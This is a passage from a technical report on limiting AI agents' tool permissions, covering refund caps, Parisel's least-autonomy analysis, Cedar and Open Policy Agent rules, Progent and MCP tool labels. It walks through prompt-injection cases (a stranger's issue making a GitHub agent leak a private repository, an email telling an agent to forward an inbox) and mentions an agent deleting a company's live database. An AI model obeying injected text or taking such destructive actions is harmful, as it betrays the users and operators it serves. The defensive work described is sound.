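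Noma treats the leak as a flaw that no code patch can fix, while Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) calls the agent misconfigured. Both descriptions seem fair, since the model obeyed a stranger but could leak a private file only because the workflow had access to one.

Four months earlier, GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) had also warned that a hijacked agent could put secrets into public issues, pull requests and comments. GitHub's first safeguard was to run the agent in a container behind a firewall. The firewall blocks uploads to unknown websites, but it does little to stop a leak through a comment that the workflow has permission to post.

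Removing the agent's read access to other private repositories would have stopped this leak and barely affected its work, because an agent that answers public issues rarely needs that access. Restricting comments would have interfered with its main job. But a deployer who ranked the three permissions separately would probably have restricted the comment tool first and read access last.

### Small amounts that add up

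Repetition can also make a harmless tool risky. The online shop limits refunds to $500 per ticket. Suppose its agent accepts 50 false claims of breakage in one day and pays $490 on each. Every refund complies with the limit, but the shop loses $24,500.

A limit on the daily total prevents most of this loss. If the shop makes 1,000 refunds a month, averaging $60, it normally pays out about $2,000 a day. A limit of $5,000 a day allows for busy days and cuts the possible loss in the example by about four fifths. A limit of $2,000 would reduce the loss further but would interrupt legitimate refunds on perhaps half of all days.

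The total has to cover every agent that can issue refunds, because five agents with separate $5,000 limits could still lose $25,000. The enforcement point also has to reserve the money before each payment, or two simultaneous calls could both pass a check against the old total. A fraudster may stay just below the daily limit for weeks, so the shop also needs a monthly limit. Once refunds reach a limit, the shop should hold further ones for a colleague rather than refuse them, or one fraudster could block refunds for everyone else.

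Small reads can also be risky in combination. A rule that lets an agent open one customer record per call doesn't stop it from copying 20,000 records in 20,000 calls, but a daily limit on the number of different records would. Some combinations involve too few reads for any such limit to catch. Suppose an agent may see a group's total pay but not anyone's salary. If 12 people earn $720,000 together, and the same group without one of them earns $655,000, the agent can work out from two permitted reads that the missing person earns $65,000.

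Surapani and colleagues call these limits "aggregation bounds" and list them among the main unsolved problems in authorising agents. A call that stays within a limit can still be illegitimate. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice agent that pays to renew a document-signing subscription that is about to lapse. The vendor and the amount may both be permitted, but nobody asked the agent to commit the company to a new contract.

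### Permissions spread over several agents

Two agents can together hold a dangerous combination of permissions even if neither holds one alone. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Christophe Parisel, 2026) proposes a way to find such combinations before the agents run, using a list of what each agent may read, write and approve.

He first arranges the company's resources in a tree, with the whole company at the top and divisions, departments and single resources below it. The distance between two different resources is

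*d* = *F* × 2^−(2*D* + 1)

Here *D* is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, and *F* is a multiplier from 1 to 2 that rises with their sensitivity. In Parisel's example, *F* is 1.75 for the most distant pairs. A finance resource and an engineering resource share a division at depth 1, so the distance between them is 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.219. Two resources that share only the company are 0.875 apart.

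One agent can influence another if it can write to something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. Parisel keeps only the links that span a large distance. For a link through a shared file or queue, he takes the greatest distance between anything the first agent can write and anything the second can read, and compares it with a threshold the company sets. An agent's "effective autonomy" is everything it is allowed to do, plus everything allowed to the agents it can influence directly or through other agents.

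The system passes if it meets three conditions:

- No agent's effective autonomy spans more than a set distance.
- The company has explicitly allowed every link.
- No linked agents can combine one's power to approve with the other's access, or join areas that the company wants to keep apart.

Parisel applies this to ten invented agents in six cases. In one case, an agent requests access to a protected release and supplies evidence to a second agent, which decides whether to grant access. Both agents, at 0.219, are within the individual limit of 0.5. The analysis still flags them because the first agent can influence the decision on its own request. Someone who reviewed each agent separately could easily miss this.

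The example is the only evaluation, and Parisel built the problems into it himself. It shows how the rules work but doesn't measure how many real dangers they would find or how many false alarms they would raise. He leaves those questions to future work.

His numbers also show that the method can miss a risk. The link between the two agents triggers a warning only because the second agent can also read a deployment policy in engineering. Without that permission, the distance falls to about 0.055, below the threshold of 0.219, and the warning disappears, even though the first agent could influence its own approval just as easily. A lower threshold would restore the warning but also flag more harmless links.

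The method doesn't measure time, so it would miss the 50 refunds. It also assigns zero distance between reading a database and deleting it, because both actions concern the same resource. The calculation takes little computing power. For 100 agents with 20 permissions each, a program would need at most about four million comparisons. Most of the work would be describing the company's resources and approval rules correctly and keeping that description current.

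### Agents that need all three properties

Critics often object that these tests forbid the combinations that make agents useful. Bowley, in *Does the “lethal trifecta” kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents*, thinks people don't yet appreciate how much Willison's test restricts agents. An email assistant has to read private messages, some from strangers, and send replies. The shop's support agent has all three properties too.

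This is a good argument against a flat ban, but a deployer can often keep all three properties and still stop private data from reaching an attacker. If the shop's agent can look up only the orders of the customer whose ticket is open, and can reply only to that customer, a customer who hijacks it can't get anyone else's order details.

Another option is to divide the work into separate sessions. One session could read strangers' issues without access to private files and choose a category for each from a fixed list. A second session, with a fresh context, could then use the category and the private files to prepare a note for staff. The first session should choose from a fixed list because a free-text summary could carry an attacker's instructions into the second. Meta also allows a one-way switch within a session, where an agent browses the web first and then loses its ability to communicate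 before it opens internal systems. Since the agent may already have read an injected instruction, it should also lose the ability to change those systems.

When a job can't be divided this way, a person can approve each message before private data leaves. This takes far fewer prompts than a check on every call, but each prompt has to show the destination and the full text. OpenAI warns that approving the final send doesn't undo the sensitive read or close other routes by which the data could leave. People also miss a lot, like the testers who stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Meta acknowledges that approval works poorly for background jobs.

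Tracking where data came from could avoid many of those prompts. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a system that gives data and agents secrecy labels, which record the data's source, and integrity labels, which record how far to trust it. An agent may read a private repository only if it has that repository's secrecy label, and it may write only to places that have all of the agent's secrecy labels. A public issue lacks the private repository's label, so these rules would have blocked the comment in Noma's demonstration.

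GitHub's system doesn't enforce the secrecy rules yet. It tracks where private data goes, but GitHub Next says it can't prevent leaks between repositories. It does enforce integrity, by hiding from the agent anything written by people the repository doesn't trust enough. The strict setting would hide a stranger's issue, but an agent that sorts public issues has to read some of them. For that job GitHub Next suggests a looser setting, which excludes newcomers with no history and admits regular contributors. An attacker might get past it by making a few useful contributions first.

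Full tracking would also block some harmless actions. An agent with a private tag couldn't post even "Thanks, we fixed this" on a public issue, although the message reveals nothing private. The deployer would need a separate session for public replies or a person to approve harmless text.

### Ranking routes to harm

Deployers should therefore rank routes to harm as well as single tools. A route runs from whatever can influence the agent, through the data or systems it can reach, to the damage it can do. Checking every combination by hand soon becomes impractical. Each of *n* tools can pair with *n* − 1 others, and halving the product avoids counting each pair twice, so the number of pairs is

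*n*(*n* − 1)/2

Ten tools make 45 pairs, which a team could discuss in an afternoon. A hundred tools make 4,950 pairs, which would take over 80 hours at one minute each. The agent in Noma's demonstration needed three permissions to leak the file, and a hundred tools make 161,700 groups of three.

Labeling each tool with the properties in Willison's or Meta's test is much quicker. 100 tools take 100 reviews, and a program can then list every agent whose tools cover all three properties. This won't catch the salary calculation or the repeated refunds, so the team also has to start from the losses it fears most and work out which permitted calls could together cause them.

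The priority formula for single tools needs only a small change:

priority = expected harm from all the routes a limit blocks ÷ friction added

For the workflow that Noma tested, the deployer could remove the agent's access to private repositories, hide strangers' issues from it or approve every comment. If the agent posts 300 comments a month and each takes a minute to check, approval would take five hours a month. Hiding strangers' issues would leave some of the public without an answer. Removing access to private repositories would have almost no downside if the job doesn't need it, so the deployer should do that first, even though reading them looks like the least dangerous of the three permissions.

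A tool that can delete the live database still belongs near the top, because it can do severe damage on its own. The ranking of routes also goes out of date faster than a list of single tools, because adding one tool to a set of 100 requires one new rating but creates 100 new pairs.

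## Policy-as-code: permission rules written and tested as software

Policy-as-code means keeping permission rules in machine-readable files, with a version history and tests, and having a program apply them to every tool call. At the online shop, the $500 refund cap would be a few lines in such a file. To change it, someone edits the file, a colleague reviews the edit, and tests run before the new rule takes effect.

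The shop could put the cap elsewhere, most easily in the system prompt, which holds the deployer's standing instructions to the model. A model told never to refund more than $500 will usually comply, but AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* warns that a prompt injection or a hallucination can bypass any control that depends on the model.

A limit set in an administrator's web console is enforced outside the model. But someone changing it can type 5,000 instead of 500, and the new limit often takes effect at once, without a test or a second person's review.

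A developer could also write the cap into the refund tool's own program. This works well while only one tool pays customers. If the shop later adds tools for store credit and replacement goods, an auditor has to read three programs to find out how much the agent can give a customer. AWS considers such checks more robust than prompts but hard to audit and manage once they are spread across many tools.

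The last alternative is a model that judges each call, like the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode. It can consider the purpose of a call, which a fixed rule can't. But it may judge the same call differently on different days, as Cursor found with its own classifier, and nobody can check beforehand what it will decide. A policy engine always returns the same decision for the same request under the same rules.

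### One decision, from call to log

Suppose the support agent wants to refund the $60 kettle. With policy-as-code, the check goes like this:

1. The model requests the refund tool, with an order number and an amount.
2. The enforcement point, such as a gateway between the agent and the tool, holds the call.
3. The enforcement point sends the policy engine a description of the call: who is asking (the support agent), what it wants to do (issue a refund), on which resource (this order) and in what context (the amount is $60).
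4. The engine compares the description with the rules and returns "allow", "deny" or "ask".
5. The enforcement point lets the call through, refuses it with a reason, or holds it until a colleague decides.
6. It logs the request, the decision and the rule that determined it.

The engine only returns a decision, so it gives no protection if the enforcement point ignores the decision or never requests one.

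The log can help a developer find out faster why a call failed. Cedar, an open-source policy language from AWS, uses the same four-part request, and its engine returns a list of the rules that determined each decision. If a rule forbade the call, the list includes that rule. According to Cedar's documentation, an empty list means that no rule allowed the call, so the developer probably has to add a permission rather than remove a prohibition.

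A permission rule can produce the wrong decision if the facts in the request are wrong. In one of AWS's examples, a rule gives Platinum customers a bulk discount on orders of at least 50 items, except for limited-edition and seasonal goods. The customer's tier comes from a login token that the model can't alter, but the quantity and product types come from the model's tool call. A hijacked agent might leave out "limited edition" and pass the check, unless the discount tool looks up the products itself. The shop should take as many facts as it can from its own records.

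### A refund rule and three tests

Suppose the shop sells clearance goods without a right to a refund. In Cedar, a rule with the $500 limit and an exception for those goods might look like this, with amounts in whole dollars:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"support",
  action == Action::"refund",
  resource
)
when { context.amount <= 500 }
unless { resource.clearance };
```

The support agent may refund an order when the amount is at most $500, unless the order is for clearance goods. The shop's order database supplies the `clearance` value. Three tests cover the limit and the exception:

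| Test | Expected decision |
|---|---|
| $500 on an ordinary order | Allow |
| $501 on an ordinary order | Deny |
| $60 on a clearance order | Deny |

Now suppose the shop has a wave of fraudulent claims, and a manager asks a developer to block refunds above $200 as well. The developer changes the last line:

```
unless { resource.clearance && context.amount > 200 };
```

The extra condition loosens the rule, because `&&` means "and" and the exception now applies only to clearance orders above $200. The agent can refund a $60 clearance order, which the old rule blocked, and it can still refund $500 on an ordinary one. The third test fails and exposes the mistake before the rule goes live. The developer should have used `||`, which means "or". The first test would then correctly fail, because the shop no longer wants to allow that refund, and the developer would have to update the test along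 with the rule.

If the shop had written only the first two tests, both would have passed after the faulty edit, because tests cover only the cases someone thought of. Cedar also has a tool that compares two versions of a set of rules across every possible request. AWS demonstrates it on a very similar mistake, in which an added condition lets a customer get a discount on 73 limited-edition items. The tool reports that the new version is "more permissive" for discounts and equivalent for refunds. A reviewer who expected a stricter rule would know at once that something was wrong.

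### Open Policy Agent and Cedar

Open Policy Agent is an older and more general policy engine than Cedar. Companies use it to check server configurations and network traffic as well as access requests. Its rules are written in Rego, a language that can process almost any structured data.

| | Open Policy Agent | Cedar |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Rego, for almost any kind of rule | A smaller language for access decisions only |
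| Possible answers | Any structured data, including "ask" | Allow or Deny |
| No rule matches | Undefined, unless the author sets a default | Deny |
| Automatic analysis | A linter that flags likely mistakes | Proofs about what the rules allow |

Open Policy Agent can return more than "yes" or "no", so a rule for the broken $620 washing machine could return "ask" and the name of the team that approves large refunds. With Cedar, the shop could define a second action, such as "request a large refund", and have the enforcement point check whether that action is allowed when the engine denies the first one.

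Policy languages have different defaults, which could cause an accident. In Rego, the author has to write `default allow := false` to deny requests by default. Open Policy Agent's *Rego Keyword Examples* explains that without this line, a request with a missing field can produce an undefined result instead of a refusal. An enforcement point that blocks only an explicit "false" would then let the call through.

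Cedar denies every call by default, and a rule that forbids a call always overrides one that permits it. AWS has used automated reasoning to prove that Cedar's engine has both properties. But a deployer can still write a rule that allows everything. For example, the access-management company Keycard uses Cedar's evaluation rules in its product, which ships with a policy that lets every authenticated user reach every resource until the customer changes that policy.

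If a Cedar rule causes an error, for instance because a value is missing, the engine skips it and decides with the other rules. This affects how the shop should write exceptions. Cedar's designers considered refusing the request instead, but then an application with 100 working rules could suddenly refuse everything because the 101st had an error.

In the shop's rule, the clearance exception is part of the permission. If the `clearance` value is missing, the engine skips the whole rule, and the agent can't issue the refund. If the shop had put the exception in a separate rule that forbids clearance refunds, the engine would skip only that rule, and the broader permission would let the refund through. Cedar lists any errors with its decision, so an enforcement point can be stricter, but only if the developer programs it to be.

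Cedar and Rego differ most in automatic analysis. Cedar has no loops or stored state, so tools can translate a rule into a mathematical formula and prove things about it. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* presents open-source tools for this. Torlak (2026), in *SymCert*, warns that small mistakes in the translation can silently make an analysis wrong and are hard to find by testing. Cedar's developers therefore write a formal proof for each new analysis. For Rego, Open Policy Agent lists a linter called Regal, which can flag suspicious code but can't prove that two versions of a rule allow the same calls.

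For tool permissions alone, Cedar seems the better starting point because a careless author is less likely to leave a gap in the rules. A company that already runs Open Policy Agent for its servers may reasonably prefer to use it for tool permissions too, rather than maintain rules in two languages.

### Cedar rules in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is AWS's service for running agents. Its Policy feature uses Cedar and became generally available on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). The agent's calls to remote tools pass through a gateway. Once a company attaches a set of rules, the gateway blocks every call the rules don't allow.

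If the rules would always refuse a tool, the gateway also leaves it off the list it sends to the agent. It still checks each call, unlike the Kubernetes server that only hid its tools.

An administrator can write rules in Cedar or describe them in ordinary language for a model to translate. AWS then runs two checks on the translation. The first compares the rule with the tool descriptions to confirm that its tools and arguments exist. The second checks for rules that allow everything, allow nothing or contain impossible conditions. In AWS's example, a refund rule requires the customer to be in both the Gold and Platinum tiers, so it can never allow a refund.

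When the administrator attaches the rules to the gateway, AWS analyses the whole set. This can show, for example, that a rule allowing Gold customers refunds below $100 has no effect because another rule forbids them any refund below $500. AWS notes that the administrator can choose a setting that skips all but the basic checks.

A rule can pass every one of these checks and still be wrong. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example where refunds must be "limited to $500 or less", but the accompanying Cedar rule allows only amounts below $500, so it would refuse a refund of exactly $500. An analysis would find no contradiction within the rule, but the shop's first test would catch the mismatch between the rule and the requirement.

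AWS says that the automatic checks significantly improve the accuracy of model-written rules, but it gives no error rate before or after the checks. A company that uses the feature should have someone who can read Cedar compare each translated rule with the original request.

### Progent: a new set of rules for each task

The shop's support agent does the same few jobs every day, so its rules can go unchanged for months. A general assistant may get a different kind of task every hour, and nobody could write rules for each one by hand. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a system in which a model writes the rules for each task.

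A Progent rule allows or forbids a tool and can set conditions on its arguments, such as a maximum amount, a list of permitted recipients or a text pattern. It also specifies whether a blocked call stops the agent, notifies the user or returns an error with a reason. Progent checks rules that forbid calls before rules that allow them, and blocks any call that no rule covers.

In the researchers' example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. At first the rules allow only a search for that email. The email contains a request to summarise recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack account. The model then proposes rules that allow the agent to read emails, look up the user's Slack name and post messages. Once the agent has found the name, the model narrows the posting rule to that recipient. One of the emails contains an injected instruction to forward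 the inbox to an attacker, but no rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the call.

The model that updates the rules also reads text from outside, so the injection might persuade it to add permission to send email. Progent therefore compares each proposed set of rules with the current one. If *A*(*P*) is the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only if

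*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

Without approval, the new policy must not allow any call that the old one refused. A solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions, searches for such a call. If it finds one, the change counts as an expansion and needs approval, even if it also removes other permissions.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, mainly with GPT-4o both as the agent and as the author of the rules.

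| Setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| Rules from the user's request, never updated | 2.5% |
| Rules updated, every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| Rules updated, a person reviews the first rules and every expansion | 0% |

The researchers report that the share of tasks completed stayed about the same. This is a much better trade-off than AgentDojo's tool filter offers, because the filter can only keep or remove a whole tool, while Progent can keep the tool and restrict it to one recipient.

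The 1.0% figure mostly measures how well GPT-4o writes rules, and the model seems to write them rather well for these tasks. It doesn't measure the solver's protection, because Progent approved every expansion automatically in that test. If approval were required, the solver would also prevent a manipulated model from adding permissions unnoticed.

The 0% result assumes a careful reviewer who would never let the agent send money to just anyone. Most people are less careful, judging by how many dangerous commands Anthropic's testers approved. But only 6% of Progent's updates were expansions, so reviewers would see few prompts and might pay more attention to each.

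Two choices made the test easier. The researchers allowed read-only tools in every task if they considered them non-sensitive, so a person still had to decide which tools qualified. They also left out two attacks that steer the user towards a different but legitimate hotel, because Progent can't distinguish such a booking from the one the user wanted. GPT-4o is well behind current models, which may write better rules but may also be harder to attack. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded only 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it.

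On Agent Security Bench, Progent cut the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. The researchers doubt that a person could have told them apart without knowing beforehand which tools to trust. When the researchers wrote rules by hand with that knowledge, no attack succeeded.

These figures don't measure how often the rules themselves are wrong, because a rule may be far too broad even if no attack in the benchmark exploits it. To measure that, researchers would have to compare each generated rule with the narrowest one that still lets the agent finish the task.

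### A gateway or a check at each service

A gateway is usually the quickest way to put rules in front of many tools. A company can update the rules in one place and read one log, without changing the agent or the tools. But the gateway checks only the calls that pass through it. A gateway in front of PocketOS's MCP tools, for example, wouldn't have received the `curl` request that deleted the company's database.

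Progent has the same limitation when it runs as a proxy between the agent and its tools. A user can add the proxy without changing the agent, but the proxy can't check tools that are built into the agent. Developers can instead add Progent to the agent's code as a library, which takes a few lines and also covers the built-in tools.

Alternatively, the company can put a check at each service, such as the payment service or the order database. The check then applies to every request the service receives, whatever its route. *5 OPA Deployment Performance Models for Microservices*, by Styra, which created Open Policy Agent, describes running a copy of the engine beside each service. Requests for a decision then don't have to cross the network, and each service can keep working when others become unavailable. But the company has to keep many copies up to date, and each copy has less information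 about the task than a gateway near the agent.

In both arrangements the company has to decide what happens when the engine doesn't respond. The sample configuration in Open Policy Agent's *Performance* has the program in front of the service wait up to half a second for a decision and refuse the request if none arrives. Allowing the request instead would keep the shop running during a fault but leave its refunds unchecked. Refusing makes more sense for refunds, while the shop might accept the risk for parcel tracking.

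The shop could enforce rules about the agent's task in a gateway and absolute limits in the payment service, so that the $500 limit still applies if an agent finds a way around the gateway.

Delay is unlikely to decide whether to write permission rules as code. Open Policy Agent's *Policy Performance* mentions a target of about one millisecond for a decision where speed matters. At that rate, 50 checks would add a twentieth of a second to a job, whereas participants in Yan's study took about eight seconds to answer a single approval prompt. But Open Policy Agent's guide to measuring the delay reports no results that show whether the target is met. Cedar performed far better than Rego in a comparison by Cedar's designers, and according to AWS, its evaluation time grows at most linearly in common cases.

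Generating rules must take much longer than checking them. After a tool call, Progent prompts a model to decide whether the rules need an update and, if so, prompts it again to write one. This can add two model calls to each tool call, and Shi and colleagues don't report how long they take.

### Shared rules and shared mistakes

Policy-as-code lets a company manage permissions as carefully as it manages its software. If a shop has five agents that can issue refunds, one edit changes the limit for all of them, so no agent keeps the old limit by accident. If complaints rise after an edit, the shop can restore the previous version within minutes. When an accountant asks why an agent refunded $480 in March, the shop can look up the decision and the version of the rule that applied that day.

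These benefits depend on people's habits as much as on the format. If everyone approves edits to the rule file without reading them, the file offers little more protection than the web console.

An error in a shared rule can affect every agent at once, whereas a bug in the refund tool's own code affects only refunds. If 50 agents each make 200 calls a day and a new rule wrongly refuses 5% of them, it will block 500 calls on the first day. The same error in one agent's settings would block 10. Tests and quick rollback reduce this risk, and both are reasons to use policy-as-code, but an untested central rule may well be worse than 50 separate permission lists.

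Deciding what the rules should be is also hard. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that the user's request may be the only statement of what an agent is meant to do, and that it often leaves out details. A request to "sort out this customer's complaint" leaves open whether the agent may offer a refund, a replacement or only an apology. Someone at the shop has to decide which of these to allow, and writing the rule in Cedar doesn't make that decision easier.

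The available tools may also be too low-level for a useful rule. An agent that works through a web browser may have only clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about where it is allowed to click would break as soon as the page changed. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a system that instead checks the messages the browser sends to the website. The browser has to send a message to request a purchase, whichever clicks led to it, so a rule can refer to that message.

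Some distinctions may never fit into a rule. If two customers each ask for a $60 refund on a broken kettle and one of them is lying, the agent sends the policy engine the same request for both, so the engine has to return the same answer. More facts could help, such as a photograph of the kettle or the customer's history of claims, but someone or something would have to judge them. The Progent paper acknowledges a similar gap for attacks that stay within the permissions the task needs.

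Policy-as-code is most useful for limits that a company can state exactly and wants to apply every time, such as amounts, recipients and forbidden operations. A model or a person can judge the tool calls within those limits. AWS argues that companies need mathematical certainty about their policies. That is right for exact limits, but a proof that a rule allows only refunds up to $500 doesn't show that $500 is a sensible limit.

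### Log first, then ask, then refuse

A new rule will usually block some calls that nobody had considered. The shop can find many of them by introducing the rule in stages.

In the first stage, the new rule's results are logged but not enforced. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes how AgentCore does this. The engine evaluates the rule against every real request and counts how often it matches and, more usefully, how often it would have changed the outcome. If the second count stays at zero, AWS treats that as a sign that the rule won't block current traffic.

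A short test can miss rare cases. If calls are independent and a fraction *f* of them are wrongly denied, the chance that *n* calls pass without a wrongful denial is (1 − *f*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *f* is about 3/*n*. After a month with 1,000 refunds and no changed outcome, the shop can therefore be fairly confident only that the true rate is below 0.3%. To be as confident that it is below 0.1%, the shop would need about 3,000 refunds with no changed outcome, which would take three months. The test should also cover unusual periods, such as the returns after Christmas.

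A changed outcome may be a wrongful denial, or the rule may have caught a refund that the shop would want to stop. In the second stage, the enforcement point sends a colleague each call that the rule would refuse, and the colleague's decisions help to distinguish wrongful denials from correct ones. AWS describes only logging and enforcement, so the shop would have to build this stage itself.

Suppose the refund rule would have refused 26 of the month's 1,000 refunds, 20 because they exceeded $500 and 6 because they were for clearance goods. Over the next month a colleague reviews a similar set of cases and approves 18 of the 20 large refunds but only one of the 6 clearance refunds, for an item that arrived broken. The shop can then refuse clearance refunds automatically unless the item arrived broken. Large refunds should probably stay at "ask" permanently, because a rule that refused them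 would be wrong nine times out of ten.

The asking stage works only if the colleague reads each case, which is realistic at 26 cases a month. If there were 26 an hour, the colleague might begin to approve them without reading them, and the shop would mistake those approvals for evidence that the rule was too strict.

In the third stage, the rule blocks calls automatically. The shop should still be able to reverse this quickly. In AgentCore, an administrator can return a rule to logging without deleting it, and the change takes effect within a few seconds. Promoting one rule at a time is also sensible, because AWS tests each logged rule against the active rules but not against the other logged ones. Two new rules could have a combined effect that doesn't appear in either rule's count.

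Some rules should skip these stages and take effect on the first day. A rule that only logs prevents nothing, so an agent could still delete the live database during the month of logging. If the agent never legitimately needs an action, blocking it immediately does almost no harm.

### When a plain list is enough

A team that uses a policy engine has to host and maintain it, connect every tool to it and learn its language. That is probably too much work for the shop's support agent, which has three tools and is run by one team. The team can instead list the three tools in a configuration file, refuse everything else, and write the $500 limit into the refund tool.

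If the team keeps the file under version control and has a second person read each change, it already gets much of the benefit of policy-as-code. It can also write the three refund tests without a policy engine, because the tests can run directly against the refund tool.

The list is no longer enough once its entries need conditions, a second team's agent uses the same tools, or someone outside the team has to check the rules. An early sign is the same limit appearing in two places with different values, and by then the shop has probably already had a refund request that one agent would allow and another would refuse.

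## Many plugins and tools discovered at run time

A short list of permitted tools works for the shop's support agent, which has three tools. A larger company might have 40 agents and 120 tools, most of them from plugins, the add-ons that give an agent more tools. Whoever keeps the list by hand has to decide whether each agent may use each tool, which takes 40 × 120 = 4,800 decisions, or 80 hours at one minute each. Every new tool adds 40 decisions, and every new agent adds 120.

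A developer in a hurry is likely to write one entry that allows everything a plugin offers, such as "all tools from the courier's server". That entry also allows any tools the courier adds later. If the developer names each tool instead, a new tool stays blocked until someone updates the list, even if it is harmless.

### Rules over labels

The company can instead label its tools and write rules about the labels. Suppose three yes/no labels record whether a tool can write or only read, whether it reaches outside the company, and whether its effects are reversible. That gives at most 8 kinds of tool. Separate rules for each of the 40 agents would need 320 decisions, and labelling 120 tools would need another 360. If the agents fall into five groups that share rules, the total drops from 680 to 400.

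The rules for one group might look like this:

| Labels on the tool | Decision |
|---|---|
| Only reads, inside the company | Allow |
| Only reads, outside the company | Allow, but treat the result as untrusted |
| Writes inside the company, reversible | Allow |
| Writes outside the company, or irreversible | Ask a person |
| Any label missing | Refuse |

In Cedar, the first row could be a single rule:

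```
permit (
  principal,
  action == Action::"call",
  resource
)
when { resource.readsOnly && resource.inside };
```

If the company later adds a stock-checking tool and gives it both labels, every agent in the group can use it without a change to the rules. If nobody has labelled the tool, the engine skips the rule and denies the call.

Three labels are too few for some decisions. For example, a tool that reads stock levels and one that reads salaries would get the same labels. The company could add a fourth label for sensitive data, but each extra yes/no label doubles the number of possible kinds of tool. A limit such as the $500 refund cap would still need its own rule. Labels work best as a broad default, with separate rules for the few tools that need exact limits.

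### A study of 177,436 tools

The number of tools is growing much faster than anyone could review them by hand. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) counted about 4,900 public MCP tools in January 2025 and 177,436 in February 2026. They came from GitHub and Smithery, a registry of MCP servers. From 73,338 candidates, Stein removed duplicates and servers that no GitHub user had starred. A language model then checked whether the rest were genuine MCP servers, and Stein kept the 19,388 that passed and clearly listed their tools.

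The model also sorted the tools into those that read data (perception), those that analyse it (reasoning) and those that change something outside the agent (action). Fourteen people checked 100 tools each and agreed with the model 81% of the time. Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools' share of use rose from 27% to 65%, largely because of tools that control a browser or a whole computer.

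"Use" here means downloads. Stein matched 3,854 of the servers to monthly download counts from the main public package registries for JavaScript and Python, and counted each download as one use of every tool on the server. If a server has nine tools that write and one that reads, 90% of its counted use is action, even if agents only call the tool that reads. The method also leaves out many remotely hosted servers and the connectors built into chat applications.

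Stein couldn't observe whether agents ever called the tools people installed, and cautions that the downloads may mostly reflect what developers are trying out. The rise from 27% to 65% is therefore good evidence that developers install more tools that can change things, but weaker evidence of what agents do with them.

AI is also helping to write the tools. The share of new servers with signs of AI help in their first month rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. The signs include a coding agent named as co-author of a change, or a settings file for such an agent. A server with one sign is counted whether an agent wrote all of it or only fixed a typo, and help that left no trace is missed. The share doesn't measure quality, but its rise suggests that developers can now produce servers with less effort, while a careful review probably still takes a person about as long as before.

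### How an agent discovers a tool

The important number for a company is how many tools its agents can reach. No company needs to connect its agents to 177,436 tools, but dynamic tool discovery can change the number within reach while an agent is working.

An MCP host often requests a server's tool list at the start of a session, and the list can include labels describing how each tool behaves. Under the July 2026 version of the standard (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the server also sets how long the host can reuse the list.

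The list of tools can change during a session. The Model Context Protocol's Python documentation gives the example of a task-tracking server that offers a tool called `enable_reports`. When the agent calls it, the server adds another tool, `sprint_report`, and sends a notice that the list has changed. The host requests the list again and finds the new tool. The agent can now call a tool that didn't exist when the session began and that no person has reviewed.

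A company can't count on the notice. The host has to subscribe to it, and the current draft of the Model Context Protocol specification only recommends that servers send it. Some hosts have also ignored it. A user reports in *MCP*, a request on Cursor's forum, that Cursor's command-line program didn't fetch the new list until the session restarted. It is safer to compare each new list with the last approved one, whether or not a notice arrives.

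Names can also cause mistakes, because two servers may each offer a tool called `search`. A rule that allows `search` by name alone could allow a tool from an unknown server, so the rule should also identify the server. According to the specification, even server names may not be unique, so the rule could use, for example, an address that the company has registered.

The July version also puts the tool's name in a header, a short field at the front of the request, so a gateway can check the name without reading the rest. The name is enough to apply a rule about labels, but to enforce the $500 refund cap the gateway also needs the amount, which is normally in the body of the request.

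### Labels written by the tool's author

MCP has four optional labels for a tool's behaviour, which it calls annotations.

| Label | What it indicates | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | No |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something, rather than only add to it | Yes |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | No |
| `openWorldHint` | It deals with outside systems or people | Yes |

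None of them covers reversibility. An author could reasonably mark an email tool as non-destructive because sending an email only adds a message, but nobody can take the email back. According to MCPProxy's *Deep Dive* (2026), MCP developers have discussed a proposal to label effects that users can undo.

A larger problem is that the server's author writes the labels, so a malicious author can mark a tool that deletes files as read-only. The specification therefore requires hosts to treat labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. In a March 2026 post, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol recall co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asking how a client could use a flag it can't trust. They answer that a policy engine can weigh labels alongside other evidence, but that guarantees have to come from sandboxes and network controls.

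Tool descriptions can also be wrong through honest mistakes. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 19,200 tool descriptions with the underlying code and found a mismatch in 9.93% of them. In one illustration, a tool described as a weather lookup also stores the user's city and sends it to an analytics service. The researchers used a language model to find the mismatches, so some are probably wrong. Most often, the tool did less than its description said, which is usually a nuisance rather than a danger.

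Many tools have no labels, though estimates of the share vary widely. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, collected 98,291 tools from remote servers in the official MCP registry and found that 26% had none. But 45% of those tools came from one publisher that labels everything, and excluding it raises the unlabeled share to 47%. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found that 58.8% of tools in a much smaller sample had no labels. Existing labels are often little help in judging risk. Only 12.9% of the tools in the larger collection had a label that usefully separated destructive changes from other changes.

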